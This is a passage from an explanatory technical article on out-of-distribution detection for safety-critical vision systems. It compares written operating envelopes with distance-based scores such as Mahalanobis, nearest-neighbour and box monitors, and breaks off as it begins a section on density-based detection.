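# Detecting inputs outside a model's training data as an alternative to a written operating envelope

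## Written operating envelopes, training data and the inputs a model gets right

A machine-learning model tends to do well on inputs that resemble the examples it learned from and worse on others, but its output can look equally confident in both cases. People who use such a model in an aircraft, a car or a hospital therefore need a way to tell when they can rely on it. One option is to write down the limits, such as daylight, clear weather and a given range of approach angles. Another is to use software that compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm when the input looks too unusual, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

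A written operating envelope is a list of conditions, which industry calls the operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the car industry's usual definition, from the standards body SAE International: the operating conditions for which engineers designed a system, including limits on environment, place and time of day. Whether a detector can replace the envelope depends on how closely three things match: the conditions people have in mind, the data the model learned from, and the inputs it gets right.

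### An envelope for a runway detector

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, wrote an operating envelope for a vision system that finds the runway in images from a camera in the nose of a landing aircraft. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within 4 degrees of the runway's centreline. The envelope also limits the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. The runway must have standard markings and be fully visible. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, reused this envelope and added a requirement for clear daylight with no fog or rain.

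A pilot can read such a list. Position and attitude sensors can check much of it in flight, using plain rules that a certifier can verify. Cappi and colleagues require that a human be able to understand every parameter. They also concede that the list of relevant conditions could be endless, and that someone has to translate conditions in the world, such as mist, into properties of an image, such as contrast. Some envelopes avoid this translation by setting limits on the image itself. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, cites a weld-inspection model for which experts limited image brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and displacement of the part (5 millimetres).

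The range of each parameter in an operating envelope is easier to write down than the relations among parameters. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish the list of parameters from these relations, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. They consider many of the relations almost impossible to specify in advance, which is why expert-written envelopes are so often incomplete. Envelopes also get revised. For example, *LARD 2.0* (2026), an update of the runway image collection that Cappi's team worked with, tightened the approach cone, divided it into segments and extended it to airports with several runways.

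### What a list of conditions can miss

The incompleteness of a written envelope is hard to manage because a network may not depend on the same attributes that people name. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the envelope describes weather, roads and traffic, while the network receives pixels, and that these are two different distributions.

The difference can be seen in *feature space*. An image network converts its input, layer by layer, into lists of numbers. The list just before the output, often a few hundred numbers long, gives the image a position in a space with that many dimensions. Two images are close together in this space if the network computes similar numbers for them, whether or not a person would think they look alike.

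de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used those positions to find out what ten large models of tissue images attend to. They took 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and looked up the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch in feature space. Their robustness index is a ratio:

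R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

A value above 1 means that biology outweighs the place of origin. Only one model scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the features of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the medical centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. Centres differ in their stains and scanners, which leaves traces that an envelope specifying tissue type and staining method would probably not mention. These traces also contribute to errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier on Phikon-v2's features got the cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch being classified, against 20% by chance. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports an evaluation of 20 more recent models in which none was fully robust to differences between centres.

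A hospital could add approved centres to its envelope once it knew of this. Other dependencies are harder to put into words. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can tell a patient's sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) filtered photographs to keep only about 5% of their spatial frequencies (the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image), and the networks still labelled some classes of object correctly. Nobody could write that 5% into an envelope whose parameters must all be understandable.

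Distance in feature space still depends on how the model arranges its features. If a model groups slides by hospital in its feature space, a detector that measures distance there will tend to place slides from a new hospital far from the training data, even when the model diagnoses them correctly.

### Three regions and two mismatches

Picture every image that the runway camera could deliver as a point in one vast space. The written envelope marks out the images that meet the listed conditions. The *training support* is the region that the training data could have come from. The *model scope* is the set of images on which this particular model gives the right answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

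D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the true answer. For a model that outputs a quantity, "right" becomes "accurate enough". If engineers retrain the network from a different starting point, its scope will probably move, though the training support stays where it was.

The written envelope, the training data and the inputs a model gets right overlap only partly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the gaps with a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the written envelope, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not learn the rare sign because so few training images show it. The settings engineers chose for training can also keep the model from learning a sign that is in the training data. Training data can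 fall outside the envelope too. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images for the runway detector and found that only 64% fell within the landing cone.

A detector based on the training data can conflict with the model scope in two ways. An input is *familiar* if it comes from the same source as the training data, and *foreign* if it comes from another source.

One mismatch occurs when a model correctly answers inputs from outside its training data. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the photographs fell outside the training data. A detector that rejected all the brightened photographs would, at the first step, discard about four right answers for each wrong one. This would make the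 system less available, because it would give no answer to many inputs it could have handled correctly.

The other mismatch, a familiar input that the model gets wrong, reduces safety. The same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set. Those images aren't "foreign" under any definition, so even a detector that judged the origin of every input perfectly would let all such errors through. How often either mismatch occurs in practice has to be measured by experiment, as discussed later.

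Nobody can tell whether a new input is within the model scope without knowing the true answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) therefore substitutes a test that software can run in flight. An image counts as within scope if the network's internal representation contains the features that its output has been shown to rely on. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are missing. The test is practical, but passing it is not the same as producing a correct output.

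The way an input differs from the training data also affects what a detector can achieve. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs x look different but the correct label y for a given input does not change, so p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed. This happens when a model trained on daytime images runs at night, or when a camera mounting works loose. In a *semantic shift*, the content changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older image collections, so a network would generally label their riders as pedestrians. A classifier with no label for a new kind of object cannot classify it correctly, but under covariate shift a model can still get many foreign inputs right. A detector's results on new classes are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under covariate shift, such as in fog.

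### Scores, thresholds and ways to grade them

A detector scores how unusual an input looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, five familiar and five foreign, and someone has also checked the model's answers.

| Score | Source | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | familiar | right |
| 2 | familiar | wrong |
| 3 | familiar | right |
| 4 | familiar | right |
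| 5 | foreign | right |
| 6 | foreign | right |
| 7 | familiar | right |
| 8 | foreign | wrong |
| 9 | foreign | wrong |
| 10 | foreign | wrong |

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random foreign input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 25 pairs of one foreign and one familiar input. The foreign input scores higher in all but two of them, where foreign inputs scoring 5 and 6 are paired with the familiar input scoring 7, so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92.

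AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but an operator has to choose one. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector catches all five foreign inputs but also raises an alarm on the familiar input at 7. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of familiar inputs that set off an alarm, is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses the foreign inputs at 5 and 6.

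Researchers often fix the trade-off by convention, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and reporting the share of foreign inputs that also pass. This share is usually called the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95. The name can mislead because "positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is a foreign input that the detector missed, not a false alarm. With only five familiar inputs, 95% acceptance means accepting all five, so the threshold must lie above 7. Two of the five foreign inputs then pass, and the FPR95 is 40%, even though the same ten scores give an AUROC of 0.92. This difference is a good reason to follow Hodge and colleagues, who want safety requirements to state a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate rather than demand robustness in general.

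We can use the right-hand column to measure how often an input that the model answered wrongly scores higher than one it answered correctly. The wrongly answered input scores higher in 19 of the 24 such pairs, so the AUROC drops to 0.79, mostly because of an error on a familiar input with a score of 2. A threshold low enough to catch that error would reject nine of the ten inputs. Detection papers frequently report only the AUROC for telling sources apart, and a reader who takes it as the AUROC for catching errors will be too optimistic.

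### Where the training data end

All of this assumes that "close to the training data" has a clear meaning. A training set is a finite set of points, and someone has to decide how far its support extends between and beyond them. An obvious choice is the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes around pins on a board. A model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it.

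Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed why the convex hull of the training data fails as a boundary. They start from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull of those N points tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion points. This happens because the volume of a high-dimensional body concentrates near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) observes. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius, so nearly every new point is an outlier in some direction.

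Real images behave similarly. Balestriero's team took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features. The hull of about a million training images contained 90% of the test images with 10 features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Even with only 30 features, a detector that raised an alarm outside the hull would do so for almost every test image, although these images come from the same source as the training data and networks classify most such images correctly.

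In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. A network may represent each image as 128 numbers, but the resulting points may lie on a curved surface of far fewer dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed these representations with a second network and found that 4 or 8 dimensions were enough to keep the original accuracy on two small image sets. Nearly all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. Whether an input falls inside the hull therefore depends on the space in which the hull is drawn, which is undesirable in a boundary.

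The more useful result comes from a 16-dimensional version, in which about half of the test images fell inside the hull. This let Bonnasse-Gahot compare how well being inside the hull and being close to the nearest training image predicted a correct answer. Closeness accounted for most of the predictive power, and hull membership added little that was reliable. The networks were small and the images simple, and for one weak network some distance measures did not show the pattern. The finding still fits with *Over-parameterization* (2022), which reports that test images lie outside the hull even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but only to a limited extent.

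The hull can be too generous as well as too strict. Christensen and colleagues, who work with a modest number of named operating parameters, reject it because it may enclose conditions outside the true envelope. If an aircraft has flown slowly in fog and fast in clear air, the hull includes flying at medium speed in haze, even if no one has tried it. Christensen and colleagues instead place a bell-shaped bump on each recorded operating point, combine the bumps, and count a condition as inside if the combined height there passes a threshold. The width of the bumps determines how far from a recorded point a condition can be and still count as inside.

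The designer of any detector has to choose how to measure an input's nearness to the training data. The measure can be a distance, a probability density, or the agreement of several models trained on the same data. Anyone who builds or audits a detector should start with this choice, because it determines the score. The next step is to set a threshold for the score, preferably with a guarantee on the false-alarm rate. The builder or auditor then needs to compare the alarms with the model's actual errors on inputs like those it will receive in service. An operator needs that comparison to decide whether the detector may replace the written envelope or should run alongside it.

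## Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. To build one, an engineer chooses an *encoder*, the network that turns each input into a feature vector z of d numbers. The encoder can be the deployed network, read at some layer before the output, or a separate network already trained on a larger dataset. The engineer runs the training data through the encoder and stores the resulting vectors, or a summary of them. For each new input, the detector computes the feature vector, scores its distance from the stored data, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

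Distance scores leave the deployed network unchanged, and the basic ones need no out-of-distribution examples, so they are easy to add to a system already in service. The formulas differ mainly in how they define distance.

### Distance in units of the data's own spread

Suppose the training vectors have two features. Their mean is (0, 0), the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. In ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the point (4, 0) is 4 units from the mean and the point (0, 3) is 3 units away, so (4, 0) looks more unusual. But the training data spread twice as far along the first feature as along the second. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives the points' *Mahalanobis distances*, which are 4/2 = 2 for (4, 0) and 3/1 = 3 for (0, 3), so by this measure (0, 3) is more unusual.

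When features are correlated, the calculation needs the full covariance matrix S, which records how each pair of features varies together. The squared distance from a mean μ is then

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Detectors commonly use this squared value as the score, since squaring doesn't change the ranking.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to classifiers. They compute one mean μ_c for each class c, and a single covariance matrix from the deviations of all training vectors from their own class means. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

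score(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Their argument for sharing one matrix starts from the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns its outputs into class probabilities. If the features of every class formed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and all the clouds had the same shape, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) shows that the softmax weights for class c would correspond to μ_cᵀS⁻¹. This match makes Gaussian clouds plausible but doesn't prove that real features form them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard normality test on a network's features, and the classes failed it.

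The score can still work well. Lee's team trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as foreign data. Plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for softmax confidence, the highest class probability that the network outputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis distance detected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 32% for softmax confidence. Combining scores from several layers and shifting each test image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance together raised detection to 96%. The shift separated familiar from foreign images more clearly in these experiments, but it requires a gradient calculation for every image.

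### Removing the directions that all classes share

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested a harder case, using a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and CIFAR-10 as the data from outside the training set. The two collections are similar in style but have different classes. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.75.

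To find out why, they split the distance into a sum over perpendicular directions in feature space:

MD(z) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Here λ_j is the variance of the training features along direction j, and l_j is how far the input lies from the class mean in that direction. Foreign images were clearly farther out along the 120 directions with the most variance. In the other directions, familiar and foreign images had similar averages, but those directions still made up much of the total.

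A rough calculation shows how uninformative directions can hide an input from outside the training data. If the features are Gaussian, each uninformative direction adds 1 to the score on average, with a variance of 2. Five hundred such directions add about 500, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the input lies four standard deviations out in a single informative direction, that direction adds only 16, which is well within the noise.

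Ren and colleagues' remedy, *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a background term:

RMD_c(z) = MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)

RMD_c is MD_c, the distance to class c, minus MD₀, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors regardless of class. The score is the smallest RMD_c. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel. Subtracting MD₀ raised the AUROC to 0.81 on the CIFAR-100 test and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a benchmark of genetic sequences.

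Because of this cancellation, the relative score hardly changes when an input is extremely unusual in a direction that all classes share, since both terms grow by about the same amount. A new camera or tissue stain could shift images in such a direction, so relative Mahalanobis distance is a better candidate for detecting new classes than for detecting new conditions.

### Distance to the nearest stored examples

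Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption of Gaussian clouds altogether. Their detector keeps the training vectors themselves and measures how far away the k-th closest one is. It first scales every vector to length 1, so that u = z/‖z‖, and then computes

r_k(z) = ‖u − u₍k₎‖

where u₍k₎ is the k-th nearest training vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet. If the training data form several separate clumps, an input inside any one of them gets a low score, and an input in the gap between them gets a high one.

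The scaling was essential because familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors than foreign ones, so two familiar images can be far apart only because both vectors are long. On ImageNet, scaling reduced the share of foreign images accepted when 95% of familiar images are accepted (the FPR95) by 61 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues also proved that a threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier that uses the estimated density of the training data. The proof assumes that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training data are sparse. Foreign inputs that resemble a training class violate this assumption and are the most likely to go undetected.

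A related score, *cosine similarity*, compares only the directions of two vectors:

cos(z, v) = z·v / (‖z‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the points (4, 0) and (8, 0) have the same cosine similarity to any third point. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as Sun's scaled distance. A version that takes less computation compares the input with one mean per class. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) uses the largest value of u·μ_c, where μ_c is the average of the scaled training vectors in class c. This needs very little memory, but it doesn't account for how widely each class spreads around its mean.

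Nearest-neighbour distance can also show which part of an image is unusual. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies it to segmentation networks, which label each region of a scene. For every location in the image, the method averages the distances to the k closest stored features. Euclidean distance worked best of the distance functions tried. Scoring each location could reveal a single strange object in a driving scene that might barely change a score for the whole frame.

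### Boxes around the recorded values

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software, came up with a simpler boundary. A *box monitor* records the smallest and largest value that each feature takes on the training data. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, define the limits for feature i as

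m_i = min(z_i) − δ and M_i = max(z_i) + δ

where δ is a small safety margin. The monitor raises an alarm if any feature of a new input falls outside its limits.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, take the training images that the network classifies correctly, group each class's feature vectors into clusters, and draw the tightest box around each cluster. At run time, the monitor accepts the network's prediction only if the input's feature vector lies in one of the predicted class's boxes.

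An auditor may find this easier to check than a distance. The monitor never raises an alarm on an example used to build it, and an engineer can trace every alarm to a particular feature and limit. Cheng and colleagues also describe a method in which engineers prove mathematically that the later layers of the network cannot produce an unsafe output from any feature vector inside the box. The monitor then checks that each real input's feature vector is inside the box. The proof covers only the outputs that someone has defined as unsafe, and it does not apply to inputs whose feature vectors fall outside the box.

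A box's main weakness is that it ignores how features vary together. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the training values of each feature extend to at least 1.5 on both sides of zero, a box accepts both (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7, because training examples whose features have opposite signs are rare and lie close to zero. Dividing the data into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each one removes some of the empty space. Even then, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, an input inside a class's box need not belong to that class.

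Boxes can also raise too many false alarms. With 5,000 training examples of a class, the chance that a new example from the same distribution falls outside the training range on a given continuous feature is 2 in 5,001. Over 512 independent features, the chance that it falls outside at least one range is about 18%. The margin δ reduces the false alarm rate. So does a variant that Cheng and colleagues describe, which allows a set number of violations before it raises an alarm.

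For n training examples, C classes and d features, the costs of the different scores are roughly as follows.

| Score | What the detector stores | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise Mahalanobis | C means, one d × d matrix | d² + Cd multiplications |
| Relative Mahalanobis | C + 1 means, two d × d matrices | 2d² + Cd multiplications |
| k-nearest neighbours | n vectors | nd multiplications for an exact search |
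| Cosine to class means | C means | Cd multiplications |
| Box monitor | 2d limits per box | up to 2d comparisons per box |

Both Mahalanobis scores also require a one-off matrix inversion, which can be numerically unstable. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features, nearest-neighbour search requires storing about 2.6 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the images worked just as well, with an average FPR95 of 54.3% against 54.7% for the full set. Processing an image took 7 milliseconds with that sample and 10 with the full set. Their Mahalanobis detector took 36 milliseconds, so measured times don't always follow the counts in the table.

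### Choosing the encoder and the layer

The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of formula. Ren and colleagues compared a network trained from scratch on the familiar images with three large pretrained ones: ViT, which processes an image as a grid of patches; BiT, a convolutional network; and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They also *fine-tuned* ViT (continued its training) on the familiar classes. The table gives the AUROC for each encoder.

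| Encoder | CIFAR-100 familiar, CIFAR-10 foreign: Mahalanobis | Relative | CIFAR-10 familiar, CIFAR-100 foreign: Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ViT, pretrained only | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| BiT, pretrained only | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CLIP, pretrained only | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

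With the relative score, the pretrained encoders did about as well as the network trained from scratch, or slightly better, without any training on the task. Fine-tuning ViT improved detection far more, and the relative score then lost its advantage. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features irrelevant to the task, leaving the background term little to correct. The pattern also held for a language model that sorts users' requests by intent, where fine-tuning raised the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 0.75 to 0.98. It did not hold for the genetic sequences, where the same score reached only 0.56 after fine-tuning.

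Pretraining may improve detection partly because the model has already seen the supposedly unfamiliar data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 54 models on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images from classes outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting these images, although their accuracy on the usual classes was hardly different. The test used softmax confidence, but the problem would affect distance scores too. An auditor should therefore ask what the encoder's pretraining data contained before accepting a high AUROC.

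The choice of layer also affects detection. Lee and colleagues found that early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, often detected foreign images better than the final features did. Ray combined an early layer with a late one and got an average AUROC of 0.937, against 0.927 for the late layer alone. The difference is small and comes from single training runs, but it was largest for the house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 in texture and colour as well as content. An early layer is worth testing if the detector is meant to pick up fog or a new camera.

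Using the deployed network as the encoder makes the score depend on the features the network computes for its decisions, so engineers have to rebuild the detector if they retrain the network. A separate encoder avoids this, but it may register differences that have no effect on the deployed model, or miss ones that do. Neither option guarantees that distance will follow the attributes people care about. The tissue models that grouped slides by hospital, for example, were large pretrained encoders.

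### Results from recent comparisons

Plain Mahalanobis distance has performed poorly in recent benchmarks. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tested it on images from outside the training data that resemble those in it, using a small network, ResNet-18, and the public benchmark OpenOOD. Its average AUROC was 0.69. Adjusting the covariance matrix dynamically raised this to 0.80 and also improved relative Mahalanobis distance.

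In Ray's 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.68 over three kinds of out-of-distribution data, compared with 0.90 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.87 for softmax confidence. Nearest-neighbour distance beat softmax confidence largely because it scored 0.99 on images of pure noise. On images of house numbers, it scored 0.85 and softmax confidence scored 0.86.

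Sun and colleagues had found a similar gap on ImageNet. With an ordinary network and a threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, Mahalanobis distance let through 87% of foreign images and nearest-neighbour distance let through 55%. The figures fell to 63% and 38% with *contrastive training*, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. Nearest-neighbour distance did better in both cases, but a method that lets through 38% of foreign images would still be a poor basis for a safety case.

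These rankings may not hold on other networks. Three teams measured Mahalanobis distance with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for the plain version, Sun and colleagues report 0.98, and Ray reports 0.61. The teams used different networks, and Ray's was 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, while Sun's was 94%. A published AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how the same formula will perform on another team's network, even with the same data.

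Ray's own detector, which reached an average of 0.95, feeds Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and the classifier's uncertainty into a small network that Ray trained on noise and 5,000 of the house-number images. It also used a more accurate classifier than the competing distance scores did. Because of these differences, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the distance formula.

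### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that changing the formula would not fix the underlying problem, because training only encourages a classifier to learn features that separate the classes in its training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified those with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

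This failure is dangerous because every answer the network gives for a dog is wrong, since it has no label for dogs, yet the detector scores dogs about the same as familiar images. Switching to another distance formula would not help much, since all the formulas use the same overlapping features.

To measure how often a network's features cause detection errors, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to tell familiar features from foreign ones. They trained one for each combination of four ImageNet networks and three sets of foreign images: ImageNet-OOD, close-up photographs of textures, and plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. They then tested each classifier on held-out images. A real detector never gets examples of the foreign images in advance, so Li and colleagues use the oracle's AUROC as a stand-in for the best any feature-based score could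 achieve, and treat the remaining gap to 1 as error that no such score can remove.

The oracle is only an estimate of that limit, because a linear classifier separates two groups with a flat boundary, and a curved boundary might do better on the same features. The experiment still shows that ImageNet-OOD images were hard to separate from familiar ones, even with labelled examples of both.

Part of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle comes from irrelevant directions, a problem Ren and colleagues had identified. Li's team found the directions of greatest variance in the combined features of familiar and foreign inputs, and kept whichever number of them (32, 64, 128 or 256) performed best. This improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two ViT networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

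But the choice of directions relied on foreign data and did not carry over to other kinds. With one ViT, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, a method that combines features with the classifier's outputs, try to find the right directions from familiar data alone. On the ViTs, they gave negligible gains over plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

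Mahalanobis distance works better than Euclidean distance in some cases but not others. Lee and colleagues found it better with a CIFAR-10 network. Using the features of an ImageNet network, Li's team found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as they gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance.

Larger models narrow the gap slowly. Across twelve models of different sizes and kinds of pretraining, the oracle improved as the models learned richer features. The largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was pretrained on internet-scale image data, but the oracle using its features still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six practical scores performed worse than the oracle throughout, and choosing the directions with knowledge of the foreign data would have recovered much of the difference.

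Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier's features to detect foreign data is a mistake in principle, because distance in those features doesn't measure where the input came from. The dog experiment supports them for new classes, but this mismatch may not be a problem for covariate shift. Engineers design networks so that changes such as a slight movement of the object leave the features nearly the same, and a network that handles fog well may place foggy and clear images close together. A distance score would then miss the fog. If the network's answers are still correct, the missing alarm does no harm, because the input is foreign but still within the model scope, which is what matters to an operator.

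### Where distance works, and the effect of collapsed features

Distance can separate inputs unlike the training data well when the encoder's features capture the relevant difference. With a contrastively trained encoder and a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, nearest-neighbour distance accepted only 2% of house-number images. In Ren's experiments, a fine-tuned ViT separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly, although the two datasets look alike.

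Which foreign data are easy to detect depends on the encoder. Sun and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour distance to two networks that classify ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, the detector missed 11% of texture images and 60% of iNaturalist plant images. With a fine-tuned ViT, it missed 40% of the textures and only 7% of the plants. Testing the ResNet alone would therefore not have shown which set was harder for the ViT. Good results on one foreign set do not guarantee good results on another, as Li and colleagues' experiment with chosen directions also suggests.

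Training can also make a network's features worse for detection while improving its classification. Late in training, the features of each class tend to converge on the class mean, which researchers call *neural collapse*. The tighter clusters leave more empty space for foreign inputs to fall into, which could help a distance score. But a network can produce them by discarding whatever distinguishes members of a class from one another, and some of that information may be needed to tell a foreign input from a member of the class, such as a dog from a cat.

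Ray tested the effect with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each feature vector towards its class centre. With the penalty, the classifier's accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the detector's average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between classes and distort the covariance matrix used to calculate Mahalanobis distance.

The evidence that the CenterLoss penalty does harm is weak. Ray compared one training run with the penalty to one without it and found a difference of 0.012. Five runs with the penalty, each from a different random starting point, had a standard deviation of 0.0085. If runs without the penalty vary as much, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.012 between two single runs. Sun and colleagues' results also suggest the opposite effect. Contrastive training made the classes more compact, and the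 average FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10 fell from 29% to 11%. But contrastive training also pushes different classes apart, which CenterLoss does not do directly, so compactness alone may not explain the improvement.

Ren and colleagues' network for genetic sequences provides stronger evidence that detection can get worse as accuracy improves. After 50,000 training steps, its test accuracy was 82% and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 86% but the AUROC had fallen to 0.53. Relative Mahalanobis distance improved over the same period, so the later features still held useful information that plain Mahalanobis distance did not capture. Anyone who maintains a distance detector should test it again after each retraining, even when the new network is more accurate.

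## Scoring an input by its probability under a generative model

A density score uses a *generative model*, which fits a probability distribution p(x) to the training inputs. The value of p(x) for a particular input is its *likelihood*, and the detector raises an alarm when the likelihood is low. A distance score instead compares the input with stored training examples or with a few averages.

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) proposed this kind of check because industrial users had no good way to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop considered novel inputs an important source of errors, and compared input novelty with output reliability for a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. A system built on this idea gives no answer when the density of an input is too low. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for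 Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) fitted a density to recordings of normal states and used it to detect epileptic seizures.

The argument for the method depends on where foreign inputs are likely to appear. If someone knew the densities of both sources, the best possible score would be the ratio

r(x) = p_foreign(x) / p_familiar(x)

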